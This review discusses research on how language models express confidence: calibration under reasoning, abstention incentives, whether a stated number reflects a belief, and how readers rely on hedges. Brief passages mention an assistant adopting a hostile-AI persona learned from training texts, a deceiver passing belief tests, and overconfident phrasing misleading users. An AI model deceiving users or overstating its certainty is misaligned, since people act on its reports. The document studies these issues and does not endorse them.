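Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a mistake. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on more than 15,000 questions covering 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and another asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. The study measured the probability each model gave to its chosen letter, rather than asking the models to state their confidence.

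Reasoning raised this probability for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. Calibration error increased in five of the seven models. To check whether this was only because the models had switched answers, the researchers looked at questions where both prompts led to the same choice. On those questions, the error rose in all seven models, including from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

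Fu and colleagues suggest that reasoning which supports an option makes its letter a more probable continuation. The mathematics of the process makes this easy to see. The probability of an answer a to a question q, over every reasoning text z the model might write, is

P(a | q) = Σ_z P(z | q) × P(a | q, z).

Suppose 60% of possible reasoning texts lead to option A and 40% lead to option B, and each text makes the option it leads to 99% probable. Over many runs, the model chooses A about 60% of the time, but in any one run its token confidence is 99%. Sampling many answers would reveal this disagreement, which can't be seen in the probability measured after a single reasoning text.

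Confidence in wrong answers may have risen more partly because it started lower. If confidence starts at 80% for right answers and 55% for wrong ones, a rise to 95% for both adds 15 points to the first and 40 to the second. Reasoning may therefore raise confidence in general, rather than in wrong answers specifically, though the overconfidence could still do harm.

Stated confidence can behave differently from the probability of the answer letter. After considering two options and settling on one, a model may be nearly certain to write that option's letter but still state 70% confidence, because the other option is also in its context. Fu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the improvements Yoon and colleagues found. *CALIBER* trains the confidence stated before reasoning to match the success rate of a group of attempts, and the confidence stated afterwards to match the result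 of the particular attempt.

### Better answers or better confidence

Improved calibration can also come from answering more questions correctly. Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek R1-32B, which has the same base model but was trained on long reasoning texts. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 9.7% and an ECE of 0.752, while DeepSeek R1-32B had an accuracy of 65.7% and an ECE of 0.240.

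If both models were overconfident throughout, adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives their average stated confidence, which is about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning model. The calibration error fell because accuracy rose closer to a confidence that was high in both models. Ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813, and the change in average confidence can't explain that.

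On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were very hard for both models, accuracy stayed below 8% and ECE rose from 0.623 to 0.702. Yoon and colleagues had found the opposite for the same two models on easier trivia, where ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042. The difficulty of the questions is a more likely reason for the difference than Yoon and colleagues' prompt, which forced the reasoning model to discuss its confidence, because removing that discussion had made little difference. Reasoning can bring out alternatives the model knows something about, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

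The reasoning model also declined far fewer questions. Across SimpleQA and another factual test, it left 76 unanswered, compared with 2,492 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. Larger reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower calibration error on SimpleQA than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515), though it too declined far fewer questions.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that calibration error in reasoning models such as DeepSeek and o3-mini depended almost entirely on accuracy, rising as accuracy fell. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would produce the same pattern, since its error would be 0.40 on a set where it got half the answers right and 0.10 on one where it got 80% right. The relationship was weaker for Claude, with a correlation of −0.69.

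Newer results are similar. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, models stated an average confidence of 88%. Their confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models than in others, but it still varied too little with difficulty. On one version of a task with four difficulty levels, the models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. Reasoning appears to improve the ranking of answers more reliably than it corrects overall confidence.

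### The request, the payoff and the norms

A confidence request can also affect whether a model answers at all. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asked the model for its confidence, announced points for each outcome, and stated five norms, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The points existed only in the prompt, and no training followed.

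Under the announced payoffs, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This exceeds the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 70%. If abstaining earned nothing, the threshold would be 50%.

Zong and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had been wise. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

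| Prompt | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Abstentions | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.44 |
| No confidence request | 18 | 7 | 75 | 0.30 |
| No payoffs | 43 | 33 | 24 | 0.33 |
| No norms | 39 | 29 | 32 | 0.38 |

J is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld, minus the share of would-be right answers that it withheld. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if the model always answers or always abstains.

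Adding the payoffs to the other two parts made the model abstain more, and most of the answers it gave up were wrong. Adding the confidence request, however, made it abstain less, giving about 18 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. A simple version of the conditioning explanation, in which talk of confidence makes the text more cautious, predicts that the request would make the model abstain more.

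Zong and colleagues suggest that the request prompts the model to assess itself, which prevents needless abstention. This would support the reasoning explanation, but the response format could also explain the effect, because a model that has no place to write a low number can express doubt only by answering "I don't know". Testing an equally long instruction that asks for some other number, such as the length of the answer, would help to distinguish these explanations. GPT-5 mini can also reason before it replies, so the request may have affected the answer through text that the user never sees.

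The changes in J are hard to interpret because J depends on how often the model abstains. A model could rank its answers by reliability equally well under two prompts and still get a higher J under one because its cut-off for abstaining was closer to the best one. Zong and colleagues' results lie near a single curve, on which more abstention goes with fewer errors among the answers given. Much of the effect of the payoffs and norms may therefore have come from moving the cut-off.

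To isolate the incentive to abstain, the researchers kept the confidence request and compared payoffs with and without the 0.4 points for abstaining. They then added the norms. Across five models and three question sets, combining all the parts gave the highest J in 14 of 15 cases. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B on PopQA, the norms added more than the credit for abstaining did. This is a sizeable effect from general guidance, since the norms contain no information about any particular question and set no threshold.

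Extreme payoffs better test whether the model works out the consequences. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, it should answer only when it is more than 99.4% sure. But GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of the answers it would have got wrong, almost the same as the 48% it withheld with a penalty of 1. With 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a correct answer, it should never answer, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The announced credit clearly influenced the model, but the model did not maximize its expected score.

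A bare instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had even less predictable effects. Gemini answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 0.2%. Llama's result is hard to attribute to weighing each question, because under a prompt without the instruction it answered nearly all of them and got about a third right.

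## Whether a stated confidence reports a belief

The sentence "the model is 80% sure" can mean four different things.

| Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model wrote "80%". | Read the reply. |
| Its token confidence is 0.8. | Read the output probabilities. |
| It is right in 80% of such cases. | Collect similar answers and count the right ones. |
| It has a credence of 0.8. | No agreed method exists. |

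Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient has kidney disease, and the model answers "Yes" and adds "80%". The token "Yes" had a probability of 97%. Of all the patients for whom the model gives this reply, 60% have the disease. In separate conversations, the model accepts bets on the diagnosis that break even at a probability of 90% or less, and refuses the rest. On one common view, these choices indicate that the model's credence, or degree of belief, in the diagnosis is 90%. The four figures don't contradict each other because 80% is the confidence the model stated, 97% is the probability of a token, 60% is the frequency of the disease among patients who get this reply, and 90% is inferred from the model's bets.

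The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be much larger. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game with hidden information in which one language model made 62 captures while stating high confidence about what was hidden, and only one was correct. The model was very poorly calibrated, but this doesn't settle whether it had a credence, since people also hold strong false beliefs.

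Having a credence may also differ from judging that something has a certain probability. Suppose you know that a sealed report gives strong evidence either for or against a claim, but not which. You might be 50% confident in the claim without thinking that the evidence makes it 50% probable. Lennertz responds to cases like this in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defending the view that credences are thoughts about evidential probability. If the two differ, a model could correctly calculate a probability from figures in the prompt without having a matching credence.

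### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences, and that the usual methods may fail to measure them.

Keeling and Street begin their case for the literal reading by noting that researchers' sentences about a model's confidence look like statements of fact, and that researchers support them with measurements. They then rule out two other readings. The first is that these sentences are shorthand for token probabilities. A claim about how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* can't be, because it concerns a film and not which word comes next. The second is that researchers only want a useful number. Some of them want honest models, and they point out that a model could be well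 calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if measuring a credence differs from extracting a good probability.

Keeling and Street's argument works for the papers on honesty they quote, but less well for the whole field. Kim and Kang, for example, calculate confidence from token probabilities, which requires no mental state. Keeling and Street also reject a behaviourist reading, in which a credence is a number that researchers derive from a model's consistent choices. They argue that if researchers meant this, they would offer choices as evidence rather than stated numbers or repeated answers. Several groups have since begun to offer choices as evidence, so this part of the argument is now weaker.

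Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a degree of belief that is a real state and helps cause behaviour, as it does in people. A computer can have credences only if functionalism is true, meaning that the role a state plays matters rather than the material it is made of. They set aside models' own statements as evidence because models learn to imitate people who have credences. They find inference to the best explanation more promising. If a model can find its way around a simulated space and then describe it, credences about the layout might explain how.

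However, statistical patterns in language might also explain it. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that the information works as a belief or comes in degrees. Keeling and Street therefore call the evidence inconclusive.

Statistical patterns and credences aren't mutually exclusive, though, since a network might exploit the patterns by forming states that function as credences. The steering experiments in Gemma have since added evidence of a graded signal that affects whether the model answers. But having such a signal is much less than having degrees of belief in many separate propositions, so it is still fair to call the evidence inconclusive.

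Their doubts about measurement are easiest to see with token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12, and unrelated words 0.03.

| Rule for finding the credence | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | "Sure" also affirms the claim. |
| Add up all the affirmative words | 0.70 | The totals for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 1. |
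| Divide the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together | 0.82 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim. |

If a model has a 12% chance of writing "Probably", there is no obvious rule for combining that number with the meaning of the word. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, and none of the rules for interpreting them determines which wording is right.

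Keeling and Street object that software draws a model's stated confidence at random, so one reply can't directly reveal a credence. Repeated sampling helps, but the user's choice of temperature and sampling method then affects how often each reply appears. They suggest a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full distribution, but note that nobody has explained why the frequencies should match a credence even with these settings.

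Randomness is the weakest of these objections, because a noisy instrument can still measure something. Greedy decoding removes the noise but does not make the number more trustworthy. Systematic distortion is more serious. For example, stated confidence rises after praise or when the answer appears in the model's own turn. Keeling and Street propose a temperature of 1 because models learn to predict text at that setting, but this suits base models better than tuned ones, since further training alters the probabilities.

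The failure of the three rules shows that no simple formula turns token probabilities into credences. Token probabilities may still be imperfect evidence of credences, as a patient's temperature is imperfect evidence of an infection.

### The words of a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose a way to use everyday psychological words without applying them literally to the model. As in the simulator view, the model produces a character, and words such as "believes" and "doubts" describe that character. Similarly, a novelist who writes that a detective is 80% sure the butler did it is describing the detective's confidence rather than their own.

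This reading fits the finding that expert and layperson roles change a model's stated confidence more than its accuracy. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also offers evidence that models learn roles from descriptions of them. It estimated which training texts contributed most to particular replies. In two examples where a 52-billion-parameter assistant spoke as a hostile AI, the most influential texts were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. The study didn't examine statements of confidence, but a model could learn to sound like a careful adviser in the same way.

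A character can also seem to have a stable belief when nothing in the model keeps that belief fixed. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which a model must secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The paper distinguishes open contradictions from silent drift, in which the answers stay consistent with each other but the object the model would name changes.

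If a model is playing a role, the confidence it states is the character's, so the sentence is not, on its own, a statement of the model's credence. But role play doesn't explain where the number comes from, and it is compatible with an internal signal. A novelist can make a detective more confident when the clues are better only by keeping track of the clues. Similarly, if a model tends to state lower confidence after wrong answers than after right ones, something in its computation must differ between the two cases.

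### Credence as a number that predicts choices

On an instrumental reading, we can say a model has a credence of 0.8 if treating it as 80% sure predicts what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts, of which three asked how probable the outcome was and 13 asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number z for each case that would account for all 16 replies. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

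logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive. The values of α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case, so everything the model's decisions reveal about a particular case has to pass through z.

For the most capable models, a single number per case, z, inferred from some replies, ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve this. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of all the available replies combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities were less informative about their decisions.

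Smolin and Wilder scaled z to equal the stated probability on average, so these results can't show whether the model acts on the number it states. They tested this separately by posing equivalent decisions in different ways. An instruction to act when the chance exceeds 33% is equivalent to a bet that gains two points or loses one, and to a rule that penalizes a missed case twice as much as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the right threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet.

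This is the best available case for treating a stated probability as a belief, because it connects the number to decisions made in separate conversations. But a hospital's risk calculator would pass the same test if it computed one score per patient and based every output on it. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their method shows that it is useful to describe these decisions in terms of credences, which is all the instrumental reading requires.

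### Coherence across related questions

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means that probabilities for related claims are consistent with each other.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with seven recent models. Suppose a claim comes from a source that may be careful or careless. A model gives "careful" a probability of 0.7, and thinks the claim has a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall chance should be

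0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit another. Potash then measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate gaps that persisted from those that changed with the wording. The last two columns give root-mean-square values from this subset, so they can exceed the average gap.

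| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

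GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but averaging several answers would reduce GLM's more than Gemini's, because GLM's came mostly from changes in wording.

A model could pass this test just by calculating every answer correctly from the prompt. That can't fully explain the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose direct answers differed from the true values by 0.34 on average but from its own calculated answers by only 0.08. Some prompts contained only phrases such as "most sources are careful", so the model had to supply its own numbers, and these still largely agreed. The model might have a stable opinion about the source, or only a stable habit of turning "most" into a particular number.

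Other results are less favourable. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, probabilities from separate conversations often broke simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Stronger models mostly followed the rules within one conversation, where their earlier numbers were in the context. Potash's models nearly always passed the adding-up test even in separate conversations, but the models and questions were different.

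Incoherent probabilities wouldn't prove that a model lacks credences, because people give incoherent probabilities too. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. If a model has no beliefs, two conflicting numbers are a defect in its output but not a failure of rationality.

### Stability and influence on choices

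A credence should also stay about the same when a change brings no new evidence. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 that they would be scored by squared error changed their probabilities about as much as repeating the original prompt did. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed much more.

Smolin and Wilder found that a model's own reasoning can also shift the probabilities it states. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If these models have credences, those credences depend partly on the particular conversation and not only on the trained model.

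Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. They used probes on 12 models to estimate how often a model still supported one statement when it was conditional on another that the model didn't reject. In 83% of model-subject combinations, the less stable beliefs shifted more, on average, when someone challenged them in conversation, even compared with beliefs of equal strength. The probes learned from labelled statements, so their probability estimates partly reflect the researchers' labels, but the link with behaviour gives the estimates some independent support.

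*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses medical cases to test how stated confidence relates to a model's choices. The models stated a patient's chance of having a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, the model's choices shouldn't help predict who has the condition among patients given the same probability. For every model, on all four sets of cases, the choices did help predict this, so they contained information that the stated probabilities left out.

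The failures were smaller in the stronger models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices also tended to shift in the expected direction as the stated probability rose. This shift was clear in 9 of 16 combinations of model and medical condition, and there was one clear violation. Models that did well on these tests were not necessarily more coherent.

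Passing the tests would prove less than failing them, because a pass means only that the data are compatible with a nearly rational agent who believes the stated number. An agent that wrote random numbers and acted at random would pass the test of missing information, and a skilled deceiver could pass both tests.

### From a sentence to an inner state

A model trained on what people write can produce the sentence "I've thought about this, and I'm fairly sure" without inspecting any state of confidence. The fluent first-person wording is therefore not evidence that the model inspected such a state and then described it. People who read it that way are anthropomorphizing the model. They are making an inference that is usually reasonable about a person, because people who speak this way normally have some sense of how sure they are.

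Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a model would write "I'm fairly sure" 90% of the time whether or not it inspected its internal state, the phrase is not evidence of inspection. Better evidence would be something that differs between the two cases, such as a stated number that changes with the relevant activations while the answer stays the same. Even this would not establish inspection, because a state can affect a report without being examined, just as a fever can make people irritable before they know they have one.

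A stated "80%" can reflect an internal signal even though the model produces it by predicting the next token. Next-token prediction describes the task without specifying how the model performs it, and predicting which number should follow an answer may require some assessment of the answer. In the experiments on Gemma, some activations affected both the stated confidence and the decision to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* interprets stated and token confidence as two incomplete readouts of a richer internal representation.

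In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) call views "inflationist" if they accept at least some attributions of mental states to language models, and "deflationist" if they are more sceptical. A deflationist about credences can still accept that the internal signal exists, because that is a finding about activations. Calling the signal a credence is a further claim about the role it plays across the model's answers and choices.

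## How readers respond to a model's statements of doubt

Readers have to decide how to respond to a model's stated confidence, whether or not it expresses a degree of belief. Most rely on habits they learned from talking to other people.

### Why doubt is informative between people

When a colleague says "I'm not sure, but I think the meeting is on Tuesday", the listener has good reason to check. The colleague has probably tried to remember the day and noticed that the memory was faint. The colleague also had a reason to hide the doubt, because people who hedge are less persuasive and may look less competent.

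*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on human conversation and reports that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Trust in speakers who hedge holds up better. To avoid being misled, listeners also judge how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim sounds, which psychologists call "epistemic vigilance".

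People also hedge out of politeness, especially towards a boss or a teacher, and listeners take this into account. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Across studies, people used the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

How much a listener learns from a phrase of doubt depends on how much more often the speaker uses it with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a person answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says "I'm not sure" with 8 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Only 8 of the 22 answers with the phrase, or 36%, are then right. If the person instead says it with 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, 80% of the answers with the phrase are right, the same as for answers without it, so the listener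 learns nothing from the phrase.

### What carries over to a model

A model has no reputation among colleagues to protect and usually no record of its mistakes in earlier conversations. Its developer may lose customers, but that can affect the model's wording only through training or instructions. Training has tended to penalize doubt whether or not it was justified.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model of the kind used in RLHF. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies consisting only of a phrase such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, phrases expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. The replies contained no answers, so correctness could not affect the scores.

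The human ratings used to train that reward model were also slightly less favorable to expressions of doubt, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Hedged answers may also have been wrong more often, which could explain some of this difference.

A model's phrase of doubt can contain some information about its answer. The experiments on Gemma found that activations formed before the model is asked for its confidence affect the confidence it states. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models, all from 2023 or earlier, and found that they were right in 32% of answers with a phrase of doubt and 53% of those with a phrase of certainty. Guessing would have given 25%. Readers therefore had reason to treat doubt as a warning, but they would have been wrong nearly half the time if they had accepted every answer stated with certainty.

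People also use such phrases fairly consistently, while models may not. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Whether the models expressed their confidence in words or numbers varied widely with the role, and so did how well that confidence matched their accuracy. A user who learns how often a model is right when it says "fairly sure" in one setting can't assume that it will be right as often in another.

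### How people act on certainty and doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested readers with a game. Participants in the United States saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's". They chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look up the correct one later. The researchers never showed Marvin's answer in this version, so participants had to decide mostly from the phrase.

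The 25 participants saw 106 questions each. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after either a phrase of certainty or a plain opening such as "The answer is". After a phrase of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers thus seem to treat an answer without any comment on its reliability as a confident one.

Models rarely expressed doubt unless a user asked. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of answers from the 2023 models contained any phrase of certainty or doubt. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from extracts. It answered incorrectly 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

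In three further versions of the game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each, saw Marvin's full answers and received feedback after every round. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In one version, the right answers were always worded with certainty and the wrong ones with doubt, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two versions, the researchers put five misleading phrases among the first 20 rounds.

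| Misleading phrases | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with phrases of certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with phrases of doubt | 66% | 98% |

False doubt did more damage at first, but participants recovered from it fully once the phrases became reliable. They did not recover fully from false certainty, which also affected how they read doubt. Participants exposed to false certainty relied on 9% of Marvin's doubtful answers, compared with 3% in the version without feedback, even though every doubtful answer in their game was wrong.

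In the first 20 rounds, participants accepted 81% of the overconfident Marvin's certain answers, though only 66% of those answers were right. Under the scoring, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up gains zero. A participant who couldn't tell when Marvin's certainty was justified should therefore have accepted every certain answer. Zhou and colleagues describe participants as relying too much on Marvin, but the fault lay more in Marvin's phrases than in the participants' judgement.

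The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't taking part seriously, so the high scores may overstate how quickly ordinary users learn how much to trust a model's phrases.

### First-person and impersonal doubt

A model can present doubt as its own ("I'm not sure") or as a property of the subject ("The answer is unclear"). *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of hedge using medical information. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result: people were less likely to rely on answers with first-person hedges than on answers with impersonal ones.

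Doubt stated in the first person seems to work better as a warning. Whether it helps readers depends on whether the answers it accompanies are wrong, since readers are also worse off when they reject a correct one.

Research on human speakers suggests one reason for the difference. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen, in which statements such as "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy than "I am 60% certain", while the first-person form seemed more agreeable and engaging. An impersonal statement can sound like a finding about the world, whereas "I'm not sure" sounds like a gap in one speaker's knowledge and gives the reader a reason to look for a better source. When a model uses the first person, however, it also encourages readers to anthropomorphize it and imagine someone searching their memory.

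### Greetings, earlier answers and subjects

*REL-A.I.* used the same kind of game to test whether people respond differently to identical phrases in different settings. Each of its three experiments had 50 participants, and the phrases came from the same 2023 models.

In one experiment, an agent opened half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Participants rated it as much warmer and somewhat more competent than an agent without greetings, but they relied on it only 1.7 percentage points more often. The much larger effect in the abstract, that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent, comes from comparing participants who had formed different impressions of the agent. People who were more willing to rely on it may also have rated it more highly, so the comparison doesn't show that the impression caused the reliance.

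Another experiment varied the other phrases an agent used alongside moderate ones. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one also used phrases of certainty and the other phrases of doubt. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the doubtful one. "Pretty sure" sounds more confident from an agent that often says "I'm not sure" than from one that often says "I'm certain".

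The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the paper's statistical test suggests. The test appears to treat 1,000 random resamplings of the data for each agent as separate observations. Resampling more often would make almost any difference look significant, even with the same 50 participants.

The third experiment compared reliance across academic subjects. After phrases of doubt, participants still relied on the agent 14.6% of the time for college mathematics and 12.0% for abstract algebra, but only 6.2% to 7.3% for philosophy, religion and law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation. If so, a reader may discount a model's doubt about mathematics because calculators are good at it, although a language model may work very differently.

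### The same speakers in two languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) compared how bilingual people respond, in each of their languages, to phrases that express how sure a model is. They recruited 45 speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with the opening words of a reply. Most of the phrases came from models released in 2024.

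Participants were more likely to rely on replies that expressed certainty or doubt when the replies were in Japanese than when they were in English. French and German phrases of doubt had about the same effect as English ones.

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", so these expressions may convey less doubt. GPT-4o's output showed a similar pattern, with 59% of the Japanese phrases it produced on request expressing doubt, compared with about 4% of the English ones.

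The comparison is inexact because the researchers took the phrases from output in each language rather than translating a single set. They grouped the phrases using ratings from people who reported advanced proficiency in that language. The Japanese for "I think it's X" went into the doubtful group, while its French and German equivalents went into the moderate one. Such differences in grouping may partly explain why people relied more on answers phrased with doubt in Japanese.

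If a hedge is mainly a courtesy, a reader who discounts it has understood it correctly. It is risky for a developer to test a warning on English speakers and assume that its translation will make Japanese speakers equally careful.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk from false certainty by multiplying how often people rely on phrases of certainty by how often a model is wrong when it uses them. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

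| Language | People relied on phrases of certainty | GPT-4o was wrong after such phrases | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

These estimates combine people's choices on geography questions with the model's errors on multiple-choice academic questions. They cover only replies with phrases of certainty, and such phrases made up less than half of those GPT-4o used in Japanese. Readers may have chosen sensibly even where the figure is high. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time after phrases of certainty, and someone who looked up every answer would have no risk but also no benefit from the model. But when Llama 3.1 8B used such phrases in Japanese, its answers were wrong 69.64% of the time, so readers would have done better to ignore those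 phrases.

### A stated 90% that is right 60% of the time

The harm from a wrong number depends on what the reader does with it. Suppose a user acts on a model's advice whenever its stated confidence is above 80%. This is a sensible rule if acting on right advice gains one unit and acting on wrong advice loses four. With a probability p of being right, the average gain is

p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4,

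which is zero at p = 0.80. Now suppose the model states 90% each time but is right only 60% of the time.

| Over 100 decisions | If 90% were accurate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong advice | 10 | 40 |
| Total gain | 90 − 40 = +50 | 60 − 160 = −100 |

If the model had stated 60% instead of 90%, the user would not have acted and would have avoided the 100-unit loss.

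If a model states 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the error leads to a wrong decision only for users whose threshold for acting lies between those two figures. A user who gains 100 units from right advice and loses 100 from wrong advice would act at any confidence above 50%. Acting is still correct for this user at 60%, though the average gain is 20 units instead of the expected 80. A user who requires 95% confidence would not act in either case. Calibration error is 0.30 for all these users, so it doesn't measure how much harm the model does to any one of them.

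A user who learns the outcomes can discover the model's overconfidence fairly quickly. Out of 20 pieces of advice, the user would expect about 18 to be right but would typically find only 12. A model that was right 90% of the time would do that badly in fewer than one in 1,000 such sets. Many users never learn the outcome, though, for example when they decline a treatment on a model's advice. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Ulmer and colleagues, found that people struggle to identify wrong answers, so reading the answers more carefully may not help much.

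### When a humble tone misleads

False doubt can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a model adds "I could easily be wrong, perhaps 60%" to advice that is right 95% of the time. A cautious user who gains 1 unit by acting on right advice and loses 4 by acting on wrong advice would never act on it, and over 100 decisions would miss a net gain of 95 − 20 = 75 units.

If a model starts every answer with "I may be mistaken, but", the phrase can't help readers choose which answers to check. Some will waste time checking everything, and others will learn to skip the phrase and miss it when there is a specific reason to doubt the answer.

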